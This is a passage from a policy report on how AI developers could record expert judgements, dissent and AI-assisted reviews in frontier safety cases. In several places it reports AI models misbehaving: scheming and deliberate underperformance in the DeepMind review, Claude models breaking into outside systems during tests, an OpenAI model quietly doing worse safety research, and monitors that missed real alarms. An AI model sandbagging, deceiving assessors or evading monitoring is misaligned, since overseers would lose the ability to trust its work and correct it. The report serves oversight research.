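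| Coded | Follow one person's judgements over time, and contact them through whoever keeps the list | Interviews take longer, and the regulator has to trust the list |
| Anonymous | Read objections that people might otherwise have kept to themselves | It can't ask questions, match first estimates to final ones, or tell one persistent objector from five people |

Replacing names with codes protects people less well in small groups. If a panel has only one virologist, everyone will know who wrote the detailed criticism of the virology test. A code may hide that person from the public but not from their manager, whom they are more likely to fear.

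The NRC blacked out dissenters' survey answers before releasing its reprisal study, because so few people had filed objections and the public might already know who they were. Lochbaum (2018) obtained an unredacted page and argued in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that its percentages identified nobody. In the 2016 survey, 100% of those who answered about differing professional opinions reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum concedes that this could have been a single person. Even without names, outsiders who know who was in a small group can work out each person's answer from a unanimous result.

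The NRC's programme for differing professional opinions offers a useful compromise by accepting confidential objections but not anonymous ones. A manager or the programme's manager can act as a surrogate for an employee who wants confidentiality, filing the objection and relaying questions and answers. An employee who files openly can still ask the agency to remove their name from the public version.

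AI developers could record each kind of disagreement differently. Codes work well in place of names for estimates, because nobody has to argue with the person who made them. Names are more useful for objections to a method, since the team that designed the test will probably have questions. Objections to a release decision are the most likely to anger senior people, so staff should be able to raise them through a surrogate. The regulator should be able to identify each person through someone outside the management chain, because it may need to ask that person what happened.

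## How can a safety case show the judgements it rests on?

It is hard to interpret an estimate or objection without knowing what depends on it. If an assessor doubts that a virology test resembles real laboratory work, a regulator needs to know whether the developer's conclusion would still hold without that test. A safety case can show this because it has to set out how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion.

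### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help an inexperienced criminal break into a company's network. It asks the model to find flaws in software, and the model scores below a group of trainee security engineers. It takes several steps of reasoning to get from that score to the developer's conclusion that the model would be no real help to the criminal.

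| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the trainees | The test log |
| The score is close to the best the model can do | Judgement about the prompting and tools, and about whether the model underperformed deliberately |
| The tasks resemble the work of a real break-in | Judgement about how break-ins happen |
| Help from something weaker than a trainee would make little difference | Judgement about what criminals lack |
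| The model can't help in some other way, such as by writing emails that trick staff | Judgement that the developer has thought of every way |

Only the first step follows from the log. More testing could strengthen some of the others, but somebody still has to decide when they are strong enough.

Developers and researchers often leave such steps out. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found that many didn't specify what would count as acceptably safe. The studies were also inconsistent about how to trace a claim back to its evidence.

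A judgement can also serve as evidence. Lee and colleagues include structured expert judgement in their list of evidence types, and Anthropic could have used its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 this way in a safety case. A diagram of the argument would show the survey in the same kind of box as a test log, although the survey's 16 opinions need very different checks.

### A reason for every step

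Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to write down why each step in a safety argument holds. The authors first build the argument. They and others then search for doubts, and finally they decide whether they can accept any that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks.

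In one example safety case, the developer can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet, so it argues instead that it would notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. This adds up to seven days only if there are no gaps between the stages, so the safety case has to include that assumption as a separate "side-claim". A reviewer who expects a weekend's delay can then see which claim to dispute.

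The authors also have to judge how much each piece of evidence adds. One measure compares the probability of a claim *C* before and after someone sees the evidence *E*:

Keynes(C, E) = log( P(C | E) / P(C) )

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of a claim after seeing a test result. If the assessor was 45% sure beforehand, the probability doubled and the test mattered a great deal. If the assessor was already 88% sure, the test added almost nothing. A reviewer who sees only the 90% can't tell which case applies. A first estimate doesn't help if the assessor wrote it after reading the evidence dossier, so a developer that wants to measure the change also has to ask for an estimate before the assessor reads the dossier.

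Once the evidence for a claim is strong enough, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument. This keeps the argument readable, but it hides the difference between a claim that assessors thought 95% likely and one they thought 99.9% likely. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how strong the evidence must be, because that depends on how dangerous the system is, so setting the threshold is also a judgement call.

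### Defeaters as an audit trail

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case. In the break-in example, a report that a criminal had used the model successfully would contradict the claim. A bug in the scoring software would weaken the evidence. If most break-ins turned out to depend on stolen passwords, the test score would still be correct but would no longer do much to support the claim.

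Until the people writing the safety case deal with a defeater (a doubt about the case), Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. They can show that the doubt is mistaken. If it is right, they have to change the system or the argument. They can leave a minor doubt unresolved, but only after assessing the risk and explicitly accepting it.

In the seven-day example, the developer cites a successful drill of its emergency procedure as evidence that it would switch the model off within a day. Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that managers might not follow the procedure when a shutdown would be expensive. They suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the decision. A dated log might show that a reviewer raised this doubt in March, the developer appointed an independent officer in April, and the reviewer accepted the change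 after another drill in May. Or it might show that the developer dismissed the doubt the day before release because "management is committed to the procedure". The finished argument might contain the same claim and the same kind of drill in both cases, but the log would show how seriously the developer took the challenge.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so other people should also look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the writers search first, then colleagues who didn't work on the case, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of defence and prosecution roughly cancel out. That seems optimistic for AI, because the outsiders will usually have less time and information than the developer. But outsiders sometimes find what insiders miss. For example, one outside review of a missile-defence system found a risk of launching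 a missile by accident.

A regulator should also look at the order in which the developer examined the doubts. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving priority to doubts that are likely to prove right, that affect overall confidence most, and that take little effort to settle. This is efficient, but it leaves the doubts that take the most effort until last. The method still requires the developer to deal with every doubt, but a developer close to a release date may be tempted to call the remaining ones minor.

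### Why one overall probability is hard to defend

An executive might ask how likely the whole argument is to be right. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for the seven-day claim, which depends on seven judgements. Three are about how well the evidence supports each stage, three are about whether that evidence is reliable, and one is about delays between the stages. They gave each judgement an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%.

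Multiplying the seven confidence figures gives an overall confidence of about 17%, but this assumes that the judgements are independent. They may well not be, since the same team and budget could be responsible for all three stages. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150% here, so it can't guarantee any confidence above zero. If the seven judgements tended to fail together, the overall confidence could be as high as that of the weakest one, 60%. The seven figures are therefore compatible with any overall confidence from 0% to 60%.

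Reaching 95% would take much more certainty. If all seven judgements have the same probability *p* and are independent, then

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

Few people could be 99.3% sure that managers would shut down a profitable model within a day. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the full safety case, and each additional uncertain step lowers the result. Authors who spell out their assumptions can therefore get a lower number than authors who leave them out. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors raise the number by hand to compensate, but that adds another judgement.

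They advise using these probabilities to compare versions of an argument, not to measure safety, and Barrett and colleagues agree. This is sensible, because a regulator could use the comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, even if it believed none of the totals. In the example, removing the doubt about detecting attacks raises the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while removing the doubt about shutdowns raises it only to 20%. Practitioners are also sceptical of such numbers. In an earlier study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

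Barrett and colleagues propose making the individual estimates reproducible through a Delphi exercise in which a language model plays all the experts. They ran up to five rounds with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Anyone can rerun the exercise with the published code, which isn't possible with a meeting of human experts.

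But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. The team ran the exercise ten times, asking the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was to prove right. The results hardly changed between runs, but seven of the eight defeaters got between 62% and 73%, although they covered problems as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators. These scores may only reflect that all seven sounded plausible. The method also gives more weight to "experts" whose estimates change least between rounds, so it favours those whose estimates don't change in response to a good argument. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to keep using human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

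Assurance 2.0 also includes a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator accepts or rejects the main claim. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the evaluator writes "I judge" and explains which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove the claim wrong. This records the evaluator's reasons alongside the argument, which is more useful to a regulator than an unexplained confidence level of 95%.

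### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

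*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. Each reviewer first read the case alone. They then checked the logic, modelled the system, looked for other ways it could cause harm, weighed the test evidence and wrote arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

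One of the reviewers' objections was that severe harm may not require exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. This is a good counterexample because it shows how much damage one change can do once it has passed ordinary checks. Their other main example is a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It is weaker because the reviewers had defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths.

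The tests were also less varied than they appeared. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were versions of the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file. A model could fail all nine because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They had tried to express the strength of the evidence in numbers, but found the discussion more useful than the numbers.

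The reviewers published a log of 20 doubts, or "defeaters", each labelled with the claim it challenges. They credit DeepMind with already noting ten of them, which speaks well of its openness. The log is useful, but it isn't a complete audit trail because it has no dates, doesn't identify which reviewer raised each doubt, and contains no replies from DeepMind. The numbering also skips two entries without explanation, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewers withdrew a doubt, merged it with another or misnumbered the list.

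There was a lot that the reviewers couldn't establish from the published documents:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, or meant it only as research
- how serious a harm had to be to count as severe
- whether the claim covered only the model, or also the tools and memory that it would have in use
- whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
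- why DeepMind considered the doubts it had listed itself to be acceptable

DeepMind has written elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers reply that a developer must still state which harms its safety case covers. They are right, because DeepMind could state a working definition of severe harm without claiming the authority to decide for everyone.

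The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind intended a research paper. Some of their complaints are only that DeepMind didn't follow the conventions of Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to create. They also set out to find reasons the system might not be safe. This is a good way to counter a developer's optimism, but their objections don't show that Gemini was dangerous, and the reviewers don't claim that they do.

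### Have AI safety cases lost touch with engineering?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They say that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Some also cite evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it.

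This criticism matters for audit trails because many judgement calls come before the final tests. A developer might decide to keep virology papers in the training data, or to leave a model unmonitored during an experiment. A safety case written just before release could leave out both decisions. Feakins and colleagues recommend tools such as a hazard log, which lists possible sources of harm and helps an organisation track what it is doing about them. They also want a "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the risk that remains, so that a regulator knows who is responsible.

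However, AI developers can't copy aircraft engineers completely. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design a conventional system to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Tests of the finished model will therefore always matter more for AI. Early decisions still belong in the record, but discovering abilities late makes it more important to update the safety case after release. At most a tenth of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions during use.

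### Does the person deciding understand the argument?

An executive can approve a safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make the decision and giving evidence for this claim.

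The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why the company is considering it instead of an alternative. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to explain the reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge weak points, and describe how the argument might need revising. Nobody can master every detail, so an executive may write that they are relying on the virology team for one part, provided they explain why they trust that team.

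The most useful part is a register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each entry records how well they understand something and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption they can't follow, they should resolve the problem, justify relying on someone who does, or not make the decision. The method also includes questions, such as whether dissenting expert views are "represented or smoothed away", to uncover problems that a polished argument can hide.

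The proposal is largely untested. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of a book about AI catastrophe. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them on anyone. Executives also have a reason to overstate what they understand. Even so, the register would be useful where one person's overall impression decides the outcome, as it largely did when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers. With it, a regulator could ask that person about a specific gap.

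### Who held which view, and when

A safety case normally presents an organisation's position, not the views of the people who wrote it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend listing the organisation as the author, partly because named employees may find criticism uncomfortable. This is reasonable for the published document, but a regulator still needs to know whose judgement supports each step.

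When authors find a flaw in a safety case, they revise the argument, and the final version may not show what they believed before. A defeater log preserves some of this history, but only if somebody raised a specific doubt. An assessor who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, but can't point to a particular flaw, may never add an entry.

Suppose the break-in example relies on three security engineers' judgement that help from something weaker than a trainee would make little difference to a criminal. The safety case could include their reasons and the evidence they cited, but still leave out that one of them thought the claim only 60% likely, or that they settled on those reasons a week after the company chose its release date.

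## What should the record of a judgement contain?

A finished safety case can leave out an engineer's doubts or the date a team settled on its reasons. A judgement record can preserve both if its writers know beforehand what to include. Most of the thirteen fields listed below come from the food-safety, nuclear and forecasting procedures described earlier, but neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combine them. "Own synthesis" marks a field, or part of one, that goes beyond its sources and has not been tested.

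| Field | Failure it would expose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and threshold wording | Assessors answered different questions, or the company changed the wording after seeing the result | EFSA, whose steering group writes the question before anyone answers it |
| Why the tests didn't settle the question | The company relied on opinion when it could have run a better test | Kotra and colleagues |
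| Who judged, with their expertise, role and interests | Nobody on the panel knew the subject, or everyone had a stake in one answer | Kotra and colleagues |
| The evidence dossier, by version | Assessors saw different evidence, or never saw an unwelcome result | Kotra and colleagues. Version numbers are own synthesis. |
| Each first estimate, with reasons | The panel looks united only because some people gave way | EFSA's Sheffield method and the IDEA protocol |
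| What the group discussed | A manager or a release date steered the discussion | Own synthesis |
| Each final estimate, with the reason for any change | The company questioned only people on one side, or miscounted an answer | Kotra and colleagues |
| Dissent, and the answer to it | The company ignored an objection or answered a different one | The NRC's non-concurrence process |
| How the company combined the views | The company picked the rule that gave a convenient result | Kotra and colleagues. Fixing the rule in advance is own synthesis. |
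| Who decided, and by what cut-off | An executive overruled the panel without explaining why | The FDA's memo rule and EFSA's criteria for yes-or-no answers |
| What would reopen the question | The company treats contrary evidence as one more thing to weigh | OpenAI's governance framework and Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code |
| The time of every entry | Someone wrote the reasons after the decision | The Code's logs of changes. A time for each entry is own synthesis. |
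| Any AI model used, its instructions and the human check | A model's mistakes became part of the evidence unnoticed | Own synthesis |

### Wording, evidence and interests

A record of the threshold should include its definitions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have led to a different verdict under the old wording.

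The footnotes in Anthropic's policy can also affect an answer. According to them, the threshold concerns teams with, for example, millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, and the suggested baseline for judging the model's help is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An assessor who compared it with the models available today would probably see a smaller effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Such a change would sometimes be reasonable. A dated copy of the threshold's wording would at least let an outsider check whether the developer changed it before or after it knew the result.

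The record should have separate entries for whether a risk is low and whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single entry reading "low risk" would hide this disagreement.

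The dossier should state the cut-off date for its evidence and the exact version of the model. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) said it had focused on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent its main draft to reviewers, and that its later edits mostly clarified the situation. The version matters because an assessor may have studied a weaker model than the one the company is about to use. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's reviews before internal use rely mostly or entirely on tests of older checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

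A record should contain the kind of information about each assessor that outside reviewers already disclose. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. They also say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. An employee could describe their position just as briefly, for example "ran two of the tests, holds shares".

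The record should also state how many people an estimate came from. Mowshowitz notes that the August report's estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

Some published documents already list what would reopen a question. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a more specific rule for biological weapons. A model is presumed to be over the threshold if it scores about as well as three earlier models that their developers had treated as possibly dangerous, unless later evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory, suggests otherwise. With a rule like this, the developer and the regulator both know which result could change the judgement.

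### A completed record

In this invented example, a developer has to decide whether its new Model K has crossed a threshold for known biological weapons. To keep the question safe and specific, the developer asks about a harmless laboratory project that stands in for the real task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold wording | "The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon." Policy version 4, 2 February 2027. |
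| Question | "How likely is it that Model K, without its safeguards, would at least double the chance that two biology graduates complete the stand-in project in 12 weeks, compared with two graduates who have only internet search?" Fixed on 1 March. Record 14 covers whether the project resembles the real task. |
| Why judgement was needed | Model K passed two of four written tests. A laboratory trial would take 14 weeks, and nobody had started one. |
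| Evidence | Dossier version 1, 4 March: the four results, a summary of the test logs, and a rerun in which better prompting raised one score by nine points. Version 2, 9 March: the same material with a corrected summary. All five assessors read version 1 before their first estimates and version 2 before the discussion. |
| AI models used | Model J, the developer's previous model, summarised 400 log entries. File J-3 contains its instructions. A biologist outside the panel checked 40 entries at random and found two errors, both of which made Model K look weaker. The biologist then checked the other 360 and found 15 more. |
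| Discussion | 10 March, 90 minutes. The chair gave no estimate, and the outside experts spoke first. The main dispute was whether good written advice helps people who lack practical skill. A3 mentioned the release planned for 20 March, and the chair asked the group to disregard it. |
| Combining the views | Mean of the final estimates, with equal weights. Fixed on 1 March. First mean 13%, final mean 9%. |
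| Dissent | The chair asked all five assessors. A2 objected to the method, because written tests can't measure practical skill, and proposed a laboratory trial before release. The head of testing replied on 11 March that the company would run the trial after release to avoid a delay of 14 weeks. A2 did not accept this. The other four had no objection. |
| Decision | Chief risk officer, 12 March. The company treats a model as over the threshold at 10% or more (fixed on 1 March), so Model K is below it. Release with the current safeguards. |
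| What would reopen it | A trial result, due on 25 June, in which Model K raises the graduates' success rate by half or more. A rise of ten points on any written test. A credible report of misuse. |

The developer keeps the five people's estimates with the rest of the record. An office outside the management chain holds the list that matches codes to names.

| Assessor | Expertise, role and interests | First estimate, 8 March | Final estimate, 10 March |
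|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Virologist, wrote two of the tests, holds shares | 5%. The model failed the tests closest to laboratory work. | 7%. A2's examples of its advice were better than expected. |
| A2 | University microbiologist, paid by the day, no shares | 30%. It solves problems that defeat A2's students. | 20%. Students often know the answer and still can't carry it out. |
| A3 | Employee who studies misuse, holds shares | 10%. Internet search already gives most of the help. | 8%. "Persuaded by the discussion." |
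| A4 | Engineer who ran the tests, holds shares | 4%. Two scores are far below the pass mark. | 3%. A1 explained how much those two tests matter. |
| A5 | Outside biosafety specialist, no shares | 16%. Imagined a comparison team without internet access. | 7%. Had misread the question. |

The developer could truthfully report that "our panel judged Model K to be below the threshold", but this summary would omit that the mean fell below 10% only after the discussion. A5's misreading explains part of the fall and is easy to check against the question sheet. Correcting that answer alone would have lowered the mean from 13% to 11.2%, still above the threshold. A2's change from 30% to 20% lowered it to 9.2%. The verdict therefore depends on why A2, who objected to the tests, changed their estimate.

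The three employees, who all hold shares, gave the three lowest first estimates. They may have had a reason to prefer a low number, or they may know the model better. The record can't show which explanation is right, but without the column on interests, readers wouldn't know to ask.

The errors in the AI summary are another reason for keeping versions. The assessors based their first estimates on a summary that made Model K look slightly weaker than it was, and saw the corrected version before the discussion. Only A1 raised their estimate afterwards. A reviewer might ask the others whether they noticed the corrections.

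Keeping this record takes more organisation than writing. If each assessor spends ten minutes writing up each estimate, the five of them spend less than two hours in total. Reading the dossier and attending the meeting take much longer, but a careful panel would do both anyway.

### A short record, and when to use it

Most judgement calls don't deserve this treatment. A short record needs only five entries, as in this example from the same invented assessment.

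| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice and reason | Leave two of the 200 questions out of written test 3, because their images wouldn't load |
| Who and when | A4, 5 March, after seeing the scores |
| Main alternatives | Count both questions as failures, or both as successes |
| Effect on the result | 71.7% with the two left out, 71.0% or 72.0% otherwise. The pass mark is 60%. |
| Objections | None from the two colleagues who reviewed the test |

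A4 made this choice after seeing the scores. That would be worrying if the choice affected the verdict, but it doesn't, so nobody needs to ask A4 about it.

A developer should keep a full record if any of these conditions holds:

- A reasonable alternative would move a score across its pass mark, or change the verdict on a threshold, a safeguard or a release.
- The choice will also govern later assessments, as the definition of a threshold does.
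- Somebody objects and doesn't accept the reply.
- Nobody can estimate how much the choice matters.

This rule is this report's own, based on EFSA's idea of reserving the full procedure for the quantities that most affect the result. OpenAI's rule for counting refusals meets the first condition. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey meets the last condition, since nobody could know how the other 11 people would have answered.

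Small choices can add up, though. Suppose a model scores 55% against a pass mark of 60%, and ten choices have each lowered its score by one point. Reversing any one of them leaves the model below the mark, but reversing all ten puts it at 65%. At the end of an assessment, someone should therefore recalculate the result with all the minor choices reversed. This can also reveal whether they all went in the same direction.

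A team might also call a decision minor to save itself work. To discourage this, an outside reviewer could pick a few short records at random and ask for full ones. It would be too late by then to reconstruct first estimates, but the reviewer could still check whether the team had correctly stated each decision's effect on the result.

The regulator benefits from short records as well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. Suppose twelve developers each release five models a year. With 100 full records per model, the unit would receive 6,000 a year, or about 167 per staff member. With ten per model, each would have about 17, which is manageable even with their other duties.

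EU law supports a limit of this kind. In its October report on how to read the Code's rules on responsibility, the European Commission considers proportionality, the principle that a duty should not go further than its purpose requires, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. It would be hard to reconcile full records of every small choice with proportionality, or only a one-line summary of a company's most important decision with *effet utile*.

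### When an AI model does some of the assessing

Developers now use AI models at many points in their risk assessments. A model can write test questions, score answers, search logs or summarise the results for executives. If everyone on a panel relies on the same faulty summary, discussion won't correct it, because nobody has seen anything else. The record should therefore contain the model's name and exact version, its full instructions, the material it could access, its unedited output, and what a person did to check that output.

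Even the name of the model can be wrong. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Mythos Preview because a quotation in it had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's most unusual use of AI in its August Risk Report was to have a Claude model review part of the report. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos 5 is one of the models this part of the report covers. The Next Web describes the result, which took 24 minutes. The review opens by disclosing that a Claude model is assessing Claude models, and it calls the draft largely faithful. It also contains three criticisms:

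- One section is "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It added that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

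The review also revealed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to record this kind of information. It is good that the company allowed the disclosure, but a judgement record would also have contained each side's estimates and reasons.

A model's approval of its own developer's report is weak evidence, because the model may share the faults it is supposed to find. Specific criticism is more useful because staff can check it whatever biases the model has, for example by looking at whether a mechanism failed repeatedly.

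After discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors, Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the affected period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

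This was a proper human check for false alarms, but The Next Web mentions no check of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless, where any missed misuse would be. Reading a random sample of those would help only a little. If staff read 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% were harmful, but 1% of such a large collection is still many transcripts. Staff would learn more by hiding some realistic harmful examples among the transcripts and recording how many the model finds.

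The scope of a search matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. To save time, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

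It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding them again is encouraging, but they were already known, and the scan could still miss a different kind of incident.

In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test its first search had covered, and what prompts the models had received in those tests. A record of the search made at the time would have answered at least the questions about coverage.

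Some AI judgements affect a risk assessment indirectly. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor how its staff's AI agents behave, and argues that it would probably notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report describes a second filter that cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also removed most of the real alarms. An assessor who relies on the monitoring should record how often it misses misbehaviour.

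An AI assessor might also do its work badly on purpose. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on the belief that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. For models able to automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers carefully consider whether an AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A person who reads only a model's polished summary is unlikely to notice this, so the human checker needs access to the original material.

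A developer that also asks a model for a probability should list that estimate separately and leave it out of the panel's average, unless the developer announced otherwise beforehand. Estimates from ten copies of one model are not independent, so using another developer's model as a second scorer would help more, since its mistakes are less likely to be the same.

### Who should choose what goes on record?

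Martino Lena wants the AI Office to decide which choices developers have to disclose. The office would publish a list of the steps in a model's life where developers make choices that depend on values as well as science. The list could follow the stages in the EU's Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would still be free to decide as they liked, but they would have to record each decision, and the principles behind it, under the relevant step.

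One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's rule for counting refusals. In another, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway. On Martino Lena's reading, OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better science could measure how much harder the monitoring had become, but couldn't settle how much loss of monitoring is acceptable. The third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

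The proposal's main advantage is that it would make omissions visible. If every developer has to explain how it scores refusals, the AI Office would have reason to ask about a blank entry. The office could also compare companies and see which of them regularly make choices the others don't. An unusual choice may be the better one, so the comparison would help the office decide what to examine, but not who is right. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, but even with that access, the teams would need to know which decisions to examine.

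Martino Lena overstates the gap in the current rules. The Code already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions, and a taxonomy would be a good way to supply the definition it lacks.

Deciding which choices are value-laden is harder. OpenAI's refusal rule, for example, is both a technical method and a value choice. A company that wanted to disclose less could call almost any choice technical, and the AI Office would then have to argue about philosophy before it saw any records. It is easier to ask whether a different choice would have changed the result, which developers can often answer with a calculation.

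A taxonomy also determines where a developer must give reasons, but not how good they have to be. Martino Lena accepts this, arguing that regulators should specify where developers must justify their judgements even if they set no standard for the justification. A developer could then write one bland sentence under every heading. Common fields, such as first estimates and replies to objections, would make that harder.

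Each company could instead choose what to record. Its staff know best which decisions were difficult, and they can change what they record as soon as the methods change. Anthropic has disclosed much that no rule required, including the first answers to its survey and the criticisms in Claude's review. But a company could leave out its weakest decisions to look good. If a record includes no difficult decisions, an outsider can't tell whether there were none or nobody wrote them down. Different companies' records would also be hard to compare.

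A mixture of the two would work better than either. The AI Office could require every developer to record a few calls for each major model:

- which threats to assess
- where to set the pass marks, and how to score the answers
- whether the tests drew out the model's full ability
- whether the model has crossed a threshold
- whether the safeguards are sufficient
- whether to release the model, or use it internally

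Developers would use the four conditions above to decide which other calls need a full record. They could keep any further notes in any form. The office would have to update its list as methods change, and some entries would have to stay confidential, which limits how public the comparison could be. But as Martino Lena points out, the office can draft a first version without waiting for the developers, because its examples can come from documents they have already published.

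## Could a regulator assess the process from such records?

A regulator could use records like these to check whether assessors gave their views before the release decision, how those views changed, and whether the company's public account matches them. It could not tell from the records alone whether the assessors were honest or right. Financial auditing is a useful model because American inspectors have spent about two decades reading records of auditors' judgements and publishing their findings.

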